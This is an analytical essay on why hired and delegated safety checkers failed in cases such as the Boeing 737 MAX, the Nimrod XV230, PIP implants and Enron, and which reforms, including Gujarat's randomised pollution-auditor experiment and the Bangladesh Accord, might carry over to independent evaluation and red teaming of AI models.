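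### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a control program called MCAS reacted to a false reading from a single sensor and kept pushing the aircraft's nose down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how the aircraft won approval. The Committee's Democratic staff wrote it, but its main figures on delegation come from the Transportation Department's inspector general and a panel of aviation authorities.

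For more than 50 years, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let manufacturers' engineers do part of its work, because it has too few engineers of its own and the manufacturers know their products. It used to appoint these engineers individually, and each had a regular contact at the agency. Under a scheme created in 2005, the FAA authorises a company, which picks and manages the engineers.

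Boeing had about 1,500 authorised representatives, overseen by an FAA office with about 45 staff, 24 of them engineers. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

The representatives knew a good deal about MCAS that the FAA did not:

- In 2013, Boeing staff feared that calling MCAS a new function would lead to more certification work and pilot training. With a representative's approval, they decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system.
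- In 2016, after a test pilot had trouble with the aircraft's trim, a representative questioned whether MCAS should be able to activate repeatedly. Boeing made minor adjustments but concluded that no requirement had been broken. The representative's concern never reached the FAA.
- Several representatives knew that one of Boeing's own pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator. The pilot judged the result catastrophic.
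- In 2017, a representative knew that an alert for disagreeing sensors didn't work on most of the MAX fleet.

Nothing required the representatives to report these things. Their job was to decide whether the design met the rules, and a pilot reacting slowly in a simulator didn't violate any. Boeing's procedures also put managers between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly so that the agency wouldn't get too many questions.

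Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016. Of those who responded, 39% perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. In its list of findings, the Committee states more strongly that the 39% "had experienced" such pressure. The weaker wording is safer. The Committee didn't investigate other manufacturers, so we can't compare the figure with theirs. Two senior managers of the MAX programme knew of the survey but told the Committee's staff that they did not consider undue pressure a significant issue.

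Pressure can't be the whole explanation. Some representatives did raise concerns inside Boeing, and their colleagues explained their concerns away. Even without pressure, representatives would have had no duty to report concerns to the FAA. Boeing was also poor at passing on information through official channels. When it redesigned MCAS in March 2016 so that the system had more authority over the aircraft, it did not notify the responsible FAA office, whose staff learned of the change only after the first crash.

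The FAA was warned repeatedly about delegation in general. In 2015 the inspector general reported that the FAA's checks on delegated work often found paperwork errors instead of safety problems. That December, Boeing agreed to pay $12 million, about five hours of its 2018 gross profit, to settle several enforcement cases. It also promised that the two most senior people in its delegated unit would not advocate for the company. In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX, unions representing FAA engineers warned that audits after approval were unlikely to catch unsafe features.

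After the crashes, the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation in June 2019 and March 2020 about possible undue pressure on representatives, according to Claims Journal (2020). In December 2020, Congress passed a law that gave the FAA a say in who becomes a representative and made it illegal for managers to interfere with representatives' work.

### The Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft with no fire suppression system. All 14 people on board died.

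The Ministry of Defence had paid for a safety case that should have caught this. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The ministry was QinetiQ's customer, so this arrangement is more like a hospital hiring its own red team than a vendor hiring one.

The official review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". According to its summary, reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much was unfinished.

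QinetiQ sent someone who had not been properly briefed to the critical meeting and asked no intelligent questions. It signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports, where it could have found the gaps. The ministry's team then rated the fire risk "Tolerable". QinetiQ had also never settled what its role was. The review said it should have been the ministry's independent "conscience", The Independent reported.

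QinetiQ had no fee from BAE to protect, but it had a financial tie to the ministry, which also needed checking. The ministry was under orders to cut costs by 20% in five years and had a safety case to finish. It also owned most of its adviser, QinetiQ. The National Audit Office's *The privatisation of QinetiQ* (2007) records that the ministry sold only 37.5% of the company in February 2003 and did not float it on the stock market until 2006.

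The review describes how a general belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years turned the safety case into paperwork. It doesn't blame the ownership. When everyone involved already believes the answer, an adviser's awkward questions seem only to cause delay. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had played no part in the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

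The same speech lists similar complaints from the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which reported several years before the Nimrod was lost. A former railway inspector told the inquiry that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" when they should have checked what was happening on the ground. They asked whether a railway company was following its safety case, but seldom whether the safety case was any good.

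Haddon-Cave (2009), in *Nimrod Review*, states that the government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations. These included an independent authority for military airworthiness and a new approach to safety cases. The review recommended writing safety cases in-house, with a major role for people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and renaming them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. However, the new authority did not get the final decision. Blackburn, in *Ministers should always be ultimately accountable*, quotes the defence secretary telling Parliament that it would provide "full assurance" while the chiefs of the armed services would still decide whether an aircraft was safe to release.

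Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable when used properly. The hospital's safety case for its agent could fail as the Nimrod's did if a consultant wrote it, the chief pharmacist signed it after a slide presentation, and no ward doctor ever saw it. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to the oil and gas industry, Haddon-Cave (2013) told organisations that outsource such work to remain an "intelligent customer", one that understands the work well enough to challenge it.

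### PIP breast implants

The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. Hundreds of thousands of women received its implants. Under EU law at the time, a manufacturer of such devices chose and paid a private certifier, and PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland.

According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and gave notice each time. During that period it never inspected the company's business records or had an implant tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told French police that staff hid the evidence before each visit. The patient who brought the case argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud, because PIP bought too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it made.

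French state inspectors uncovered PIP's fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptured implants. The certifier, TÜV Rheinland, may not have had the same reason for suspicion, so this is not a fair comparison of public and private inspectors. But the state inspectors also looked at what was in the factory, while TÜV Rheinland mostly assessed PIP's quality-control system as the company presented it.

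The Court held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. They had to act only if evidence suggested that a device might break the rules. This duty was weak protection against a manufacturer that lied, because a certifier that never looks for evidence will rarely find any. In 2021, French appeal judges took a harsher view of the same conduct and found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

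The EU rewrote its rules on medical devices in 2017. Certifiers must now visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and test samples of their devices.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after years of inflating its profits and hiding debts in partnerships, some run by its own finance chief. Investors lost billions, and many employees lost their retirement savings. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved the accounts every year. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work.

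Andersen saw much more than QinetiQ or TÜV Rheinland did. The Powers report, an investigation for Enron's board published in February 2002, found that Andersen had helped to structure many of the transactions it later audited. Andersen billed $5.7 million for advice on just two groups of these transactions. Andersen said that Enron withheld some information, but Andersen's own specialists understood enough to object. One of them, Carl Bass, opposed Enron's accounting on several points, and Andersen took him off the account in March 2001 after Enron complained.

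A month earlier, senior Andersen partners had discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, and they kept it. According to an internal email about the meeting, fees could reach $100 million a year.

Andersen would have lost $25 million a year in audit fees by resigning as Enron's auditor, so it had a strong reason to keep Enron happy even without any consulting work. The consulting fees, which people usually emphasize, gave it another reason.

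Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which prohibits auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also moved the hiring of auditors from managers to a committee of the board and set up a body to inspect the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

### When the state inspects

State inspectors are not paid by the companies they inspect, but even a competent and honest inspection doesn't help if officials fail to act on it. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* describes a British abattoir that an independent inspector visited without warning in 1994. It scored 11 out of 100 for hygiene, the worst result ever recorded in the country, when anything under 66 was unacceptable. A recommendation to close the abattoir went to more senior officials, but nobody closed it. The same inspector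 found much the same problems in April 2005, and that September contaminated meat from the abattoir caused an outbreak of food poisoning.

Pressure also affected the FAA's own officials. In at least two cases, FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's technical experts, once over a rudder cable on the MAX and once over lightning protection on another aircraft. In a survey that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the FAA's certification service thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the invited safety staff responded, and unhappy staff may have been more likely to do so. Still, this evidence suggests that taking tasks back from Boeing would not have been enough by itself.

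### Which causes recur

| Possible cause | 737 MAX | Nimrod | PIP | Enron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The checked organisation paid the checker | Yes, as its employer | The ministry did, BAE did not | Yes | Yes |
| The checker's task was too narrow | Yes | Nobody had defined it | Yes | No |
| The checker relied on the company's documents | The FAA did | It did not even read them | Yes | Partly |
| The checker lacked expertise | Probably, at the FAA | Not the main problem | Not the main problem | No |
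| The checker could not withhold approval | No | No | No | No |

Payment comes closest to being a common cause, but it can't be a sufficient one, because companies pay for nearly all audits and certificates, and most of these never end in a scandal. Payment seems to influence the direction of the mistakes. In all four cases, the error suited whoever employed the checker. Boeing avoided extra pilot training, the ministry got its safety case finished, PIP kept its certificate and Enron kept its profits. Ordinary errors would sometimes go the other way, with a checker holding up a sound product for no good reason. Such errors do happen, but they don't lead to public inquiries, so they would be missing from a set of cases like this one.

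In the two cases where the checkers may have done roughly what the rules required, oversight failed mainly because their task was too narrow. Boeing's representatives compared the design with the requirements, and TÜV Rheinland reviewed a quality system. A red team that the vendor hires to attack only the language model would be limited in the same way, however well it did its job.

A lack of expertise was a less common problem in these cases than one might expect. The panel of aviation authorities doubted that the FAA's office, with two technical staff for each Boeing programme, had enough experienced engineers. But Boeing's representatives knew the aircraft well, and Andersen's specialists understood Enron's accounts. QinetiQ did not make enough effort. It could have found that 40% of the hazards were open by reading the reports, without any knowledge of fuel systems.

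Lack of power to stop the work explains even less, because these checkers all had a form of veto and didn't use it. The FAA could have refused to certify the MAX, TÜV Rheinland could have suspended PIP's certificate, and Andersen could have declined to approve the accounts. QinetiQ couldn't ground the fleet, but it could have refused to sign. Most outside evaluators of AI companies lack a veto, and giving them one would help only if they had the information and independence to use it.

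In every case, somebody inside the company already knew about the problem. Boeing's representatives knew about the ten seconds, BAE's managers about the open hazards, PIP's workers about the contents of the barrels, and Enron's executives about the partnerships. The checkers needed a way to hear from these people, and the people needed a reason to talk. The developer of a language model, however, may not know what its model will do, so an evaluator has to learn what the staff know and also look for problems they don't know about.

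### The missing successes

Supporters of contracted and delegated oversight can fairly object that these cases are famous because they went wrong. Successful checks, such as a certifier making a factory replace a faulty valve, rarely lead to inquiries or books.

Aviation provides the best evidence for this objection, because heavy delegation, whatever its faults, coexisted with an excellent safety record. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, on more than ten million flights a year. Delegation was routine in that period, and in 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

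That record is weaker evidence than the FAA suggested, however. Many of the aircraft in service had won approval years earlier, under the older system, and pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also deserve credit. The statistic also covers only US airlines, so it excludes the first MAX crash, which killed 189 people during the same period, in October 2018, because the airline was Indonesian. The Committee argues that the good record made Boeing and the FAA complacent, much as 30 years of safe flying had led to complacency about the Nimrod.

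These four cases can't show how well contracted oversight works on average, or whether state inspectors would have done better with the same companies, because nobody knows how many checks went well or how many failures went unrecorded. PIP deceived its certifier for years, and a fraud with less visible consequences than ruptured implants might never have come to light. Suppose hired checkers in these industries complete 10,000 safety checks a year. The failure rate over twenty years would be one in 50,000 if these four were the only failures, but about one in 1,000 if there were also fifty hidden or minor failures for each of them, and the four cases fit both rates equally well.

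Hindsight also distorts the individual stories, because an inquiry starts from the crash and works back to the warning that somebody ignored. The question about repeated MCAS activation stands out now, but in 2016 it was one of a great many engineering questions about a new aircraft, and most of the others presumably had harmless answers. A checker who treated them all as emergencies would never approve an aircraft.

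Like exploratory red teaming, disaster inquiries show how a system can fail but not how often. To estimate the failure rate, a regulator would need to select delegated approvals at random, including those with no known problems, and have its own engineers repeat the work without seeing the original verdicts. If they repeated 200 approvals and found no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5%, but this result would be a much better basis for judging delegation than crash investigations, however many there were.

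## What has made contracted oversight work elsewhere?

The best evidence on how to fix contracted oversight comes from a randomised experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues had independent engineers repeat a sample of the auditors' measurements, so they could count false reports without waiting for a disaster to expose them. For about half of the plants, they also changed who chose and paid the auditor.

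### How Gujarat's old system worked

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The High Court created the system with several safeguards. Audit teams need technical degrees and a new certificate every two years, an audit firm can keep a client for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off anyone who files a false report.

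The low price of audits suggests that these safeguards did little. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, but taking all the required measurements at a textile plant cost about 40,000. An auditor who took them all for the average fee would have lost money. Many auditors were therefore probably making up at least some of their readings.

### The experiment and its results

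The sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit audits, most of them textile factories. A random draw put 233 of them in a new system for two years and left 240 in the old one:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee | Whatever the plant and auditor agree | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
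| Repeat checks | Very few | Independent engineers repeat 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit |

The researchers based auditors' pay in the second year on accuracy. For each auditor, they took the difference between each reading and the repeat reading, divided it by that pollutant's standard deviation, and averaged the results. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept average pay at 45,000.

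Late in the second year, the engineers also checked some plants in the old system, where auditors had no reason to expect a check. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, and that 73% were in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found that 59% were over the limit.

Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system reported readings as legal 29 percentage points more often than the engineers did. In the new system the gap fell by roughly 80%, to about 5 points. The new system didn't end false reporting, since suspiciously many readings still fell just under the limit.

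In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems at once, and the same firms reported more violations when the plant wasn't choosing and paying them, so better auditors can't explain the improvement. This suggests that an evaluator's integrity is a weak safeguard if the contract rewards leniency.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old system, with a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.41. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, reports a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. Part of the overall gap came from a few very dirty plants in the old system, and the estimate dropped to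 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters, which faced the heaviest penalties if their readings were reported honestly. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the regulator's actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off utilities such as electricity. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, the figure was under 10%. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where plants expected a serious penalty.

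The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution in the new system jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but this comparison was not randomised. The changes also depend on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and keep inventing readings. Without random assignment, plants could still hire the most lenient auditor, and without an adequate fee, even an assigned auditor would be tempted to skip the measurements.

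Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. They warn that the effects might fade after two years, for example if the engineers began to collude with the auditors. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, and plants pay a fixed price. National rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also require random assignment, but they leave audit fees to later guidelines. If those fees are too low, auditors will again have a reason to skip the work.

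### Other evidence on what inspectors report

Studies without random assignment mostly agree with the Gujarat experiment. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply large companies. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had visited the factory before, when their team was all male or had less experience or training, and when the factory, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. Factories that pay for their own audits may be better run, so the result on payment is weaker evidence than Gujarat's.

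Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of credit rating agencies that come closer to a fair comparison. The first compared two teams at one agency and found that the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them. The second compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

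Higher pay alone does not seem enough. In a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, also cited by Duflo and colleagues, higher wages reduced corruption only when officials had a reasonable chance of being audited.

Not all the evidence counts against letting clients choose their auditors. Even in Gujarat's old market, the researchers found some signs that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, though evidently not enough to keep most reports honest.

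### A contract that binds the buyers

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 garment workers. The next month, clothing brands and two global union federations signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), a five-year contract that required the brands to pay for inspections of their supplier factories. Each brand contributed in proportion to its production in the country, up to $500,000 a year.

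A committee with equal numbers of brand and union seats and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization appointed a chief inspector, who could not also work for a brand, a union or a factory. The committee could not interfere with the timing of inspections or the publication of reports, except in cases of clear misconduct or incompetence. Managers, workers' representatives and brands received each report within two weeks, and the public received it no more than six weeks after that.

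The contract also required the brands to act on the reports. They had to make factories carry out repairs on a fixed schedule and negotiate prices that made the repairs affordable. If a factory still refused after warnings, the brands had to stop buying from it. Workers could complain confidentially to the inspector and had the right to stay out of a building they reasonably thought unsafe. If the unions believed a brand had broken the contract, they could take it to binding arbitration and have the award enforced in the brand's home country.

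The unions brought two such cases in 2016. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) reports that the tribunal ruled it could hear both, and that both brands settled before the hearing on the merits. According to IndustriALL, one of the two federations, a brand accused of failing to make its factories repair hazards in time agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories. It also paid $300,000 into a fund for workers. The $2 million comes to at most about $13,000 per factory, and the settlement kept the brand's name secret, so the case may have done little to deter others.

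Safety improved a good deal in these years. Deaths in the garment sector fell from about 71 a year to 17, according to NYU Stern's *Research on worker safety at factories in Bangladesh* (2019). The figure of 71 must exclude Rana Plaza, which alone would add over 100 deaths a year to a ten-year average. The Nation reports that major accidents fell from about 17 in 2013 to between two and five a year by 2017.

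It is harder to say how much of this was due to the Accord's binding terms. Bossavie, Cho and Heath point out that the minimum wage also rose after the collapse and that brands became more reluctant to subcontract to small factories. Companies such as Gap also set up a rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which was not legally binding and had no labour representatives, according to Truthout. Yet the Alliance claimed in its final report that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs (Just Style), while the Accord reported that 84% of the hazards found in its first inspections had been fixed. A researcher who had studied the industry on the ground told Quartz that both schemes had made factories safer.

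The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because each scheme measured its own progress and could raise its average by dropping factories that fell behind. Still, the Alliance's results suggest that inspections and pressure from large buyers achieved much of the improvement, with or without a binding contract.

A local body, the RMG Sustainability Council, has continued the inspections. Its *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) counts 156,325 hazards at 1,773 factories up to June 2026. Inspectors have verified repairs for 81% of them, and factories say they have fixed another 7%. About 60,000 of the hazards were found only after the first inspection, so a single visit to each factory would have missed more than a third of them.

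Hundreds of factories still have repairs to finish, according to the International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire*. The local council can't legally force brands to drop a factory that makes no progress, The Daily Star reported. A contract can give workers rights that the law doesn't, but only until it expires, and the brands' current agreement with the unions ends on 31 December 2026. The two sides have been preparing to negotiate a renewal.

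### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that run US nuclear plants created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. They all belong to it and pay for it. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants visits each site and grades it from 1 (best) to 5. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and the industry's mutual insurer factors the grades into its premiums.

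INPO's members pay their own inspector, which would normally be a reason for suspicion, but each has a strong reason to want the others inspected strictly. A serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, and if the damage exceeds that plant's own insurance, US law makes every operator contribute.

INPO also works alongside a government regulator that can close a plant. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's managers for years without getting the problems fixed. After the shutdown, INPO's criticism helped force out the company's top executives. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the regulator had acted.

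Unplanned emergency shutdowns, a common measure of how well plants run, fell from several per reactor per year in the early 1980s to less than one. INPO probably contributed, but other possible causes include the regulator's tougher rules after Three Mile Island, better equipment, more experienced staff and the high cost of every idle day. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no similar US plants outside it for comparison.

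### Independent software checks at NASA

Since 1993, NASA has had a separate centre that checks its most critical software. The centre's engineers examine requirements, code and test results while another team is still developing the software, so they can find a mistake before it becomes expensive to fix.

The arrangement separates three kinds of independence. Technical independence means the checkers choose their own methods. Managerial independence means they decide what to examine, and they report outside the project's chain of command. Financial independence means the project doesn't control their budget. An evaluator of an AI model could have technical independence without the other two. METR took no fee from Anthropic but depended on it for access.

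A project must respond to the centre's findings and can take disputes to more senior officials, but the centre can't cancel a launch. The measured outcome is mostly a count of the problems the centre finds, which doesn't show how many missions it saved, because the developers or later tests might have caught the same errors. NASA runs both the projects and the centre, so the centre is a better model for a checking department inside a large AI company than for outside oversight.

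### Regulators that have banks attacked

Tests in which hired hackers attack banks are the closest precedent for AI red teaming. The Bank of England launched its scheme, CBEST, in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Since January 2025, EU law has required financial firms selected by regulators to undergo such a test, normally at least every three years.

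A specialist company studies which criminals or states might attack the bank and how they usually operate. A red team then uses those attackers' methods against the bank's live systems for weeks or months. Only a few people at the bank know about the test, so it also shows whether the security staff notice and respond to an intrusion.

The bank pays for the test and usually hires the testers, just as Enron hired its auditor. But the testers must meet set standards, and the regulator takes part from the first discussion of scope to the final repair plan. This makes it hard for a bank to exclude its weakest system or suppress the report. A bank that neglects the repairs must answer to a supervisor with legal powers over it.

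Regulators have published summaries of common weaknesses, such as poor control of passwords and access rights. They don't publish the results for each bank, and there is no good public estimate of how many real break-ins the tests have prevented. Banks would have improved their security anyway as attacks became more common. The schemes show that regulators can lead red teaming on systems that millions of people depend on, but not how much safer it makes those systems.

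### Which features would transfer to AI?

The leading AI companies differ from most of these organisations in ways that matter for oversight:

| Who is checked | How many | Who bears most of the harm | Is there an agreed standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants in Gujarat | 473 in the experiment | People nearby | Yes, legal pollution limits |
| Factories in Bangladesh | About 1,770 | Workers | Yes, building, fire and electrical standards |
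| US nuclear plants | Several dozen sites | Owners and people nearby | Mostly |
| NASA's software projects | Its most critical missions | NASA and its crews | Yes, each mission's requirements |
| Large banks | Dozens | Banks and their customers | For the test procedure, but there is no pass mark |
| Leading AI developers | A handful | Users and outsiders | Hardly any |

Central payment should transfer to AI most easily. Developers could pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue or computing power, much as the brands did in Bangladesh, and an independent body could spend the money. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. But with only a few large contributors, one company could endanger the fund by threatening to withdraw, so contributions would probably have to be compulsory.

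Random assignment is harder because it needs a pool of qualified evaluators. If only four organisations can assess a model's ability to help with AI research, and two of them have conflicts of interest, only two are left to choose from. Evaluators also need time to learn how a company works, and for such cases Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. In the factory audits, returning auditors reported fewer violations, so it may be better to keep the same organisation for several years but change the individuals.

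Repeat checks could work better for AI than for pollution, since a second team can rerun a stored test without travelling to a factory. If the second team reruns a random 20% of tests, an evaluator who invents five results has a 67% chance of having at least one checked (1 − 0.8^5), and one who invents ten has an 89% chance. But the developer would have to keep the tested version available, and the evaluators would have to know how much results normally vary between runs, because an honest evaluator could otherwise look dishonest by chance.

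Paying testers for accuracy only works if their findings can be checked against a right answer. A second instrument can check a pollution reading, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would deceive its developer. Planting faults could partly solve this. A central body could pay red teams a bonus based on the share of planted faults they find, and reduce it for each fault they report that doesn't exist. Paying a bonus for every reported fault would encourage red teams to exaggerate. The AI Evaluator Forum's rule that no payment should depend on the findings would need an exception for this bonus, which rewards correct findings rather than favourable ones.

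Frequent changes to models limit what any of these methods can achieve. A developer may replace a model before an evaluator has finished the report, whereas a chimney keeps its shape from one season to the next. The Bangladeshi factories also changed, which is one reason inspectors kept finding new hazards on their repeated visits. AI evaluators would likewise need the right to test again after each major update.

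The mutual pressure behind INPO would apply only partly to AI companies. A disaster caused by one AI company could bring strict rules for all of them, so they have some reason to want their rivals inspected. But nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in separate regions when they founded INPO, while AI companies compete for the same customers and would hesitate to let a rival's engineers inspect them.

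Insurance could help where somebody can be held liable. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks, and to require the most advanced developers to carry explicit cover for them when selling to the state. An insurer that has to pay for a wrong dose has a reason to demand good tests of the hospital's agent. It has much less reason to worry about a harm that nobody can trace to a particular model, or one so large that it would bankrupt the insurer before the claims were paid.

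### How strong is the case for transfer?

Supporters of applying the Gujarat reform to AI can point out that Gujarat shares one of AI's hardest problems: the people exposed to the pollution had no part in the contract between plant and auditor, just as most people whom an AI system could harm have no contract with its developer. The reform still produced more honest reports. Audits can therefore become more honest without the people at risk hiring the auditor, as long as the plant doesn't hire the auditor either.

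Gujarat's reform may not work as a model for AI because it relied on a measurable quantity, a large supply of auditors and a regulator willing to cut off a plant's electricity. Oversight of the most advanced AI models has few auditors and little that can be measured. The European Commission's powers over developers are still new and US testing is officially voluntary, so more accurate reports might change very little. The Belfer Center found few documented responses to the serious findings that evaluators already publish.

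Size is another difference. The plants in the experiment were small or medium-sized, and none could have threatened to take a strategic industry out of the country. The brands in Bangladesh could put pressure on factories because they were a few large buyers dealing with many small suppliers. The leading AI models come from a few large developers with many smaller customers, so a developer would hardly be affected if one hospital stopped buying.

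The evidence applies better to companies that build products on these models. Many vendors sell prescription agents to hospitals, and pharmacists can agree on whether a proposed dose is dangerous. Hospitals could jointly fund an office that assigns red teams at random, pays them a fixed fee and has other pharmacists repeat a fifth of the work. As in the Accord, every member could promise to stop buying from a vendor that leaves a serious fault unrepaired, and patients' organisations could have the right to enforce it.

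Such an office could also test its own method by letting half of the vendors continue to hire their own red teams, then comparing how often the two groups of testers missed or played down faults that a repeat check found. Researchers would need roughly 37 independent audits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as Gujarat's, where the rate of false reports fell from about 29% to 5%. There are too few leading AI developers for an experiment of that size, but there may soon be enough vendors of medical AI.
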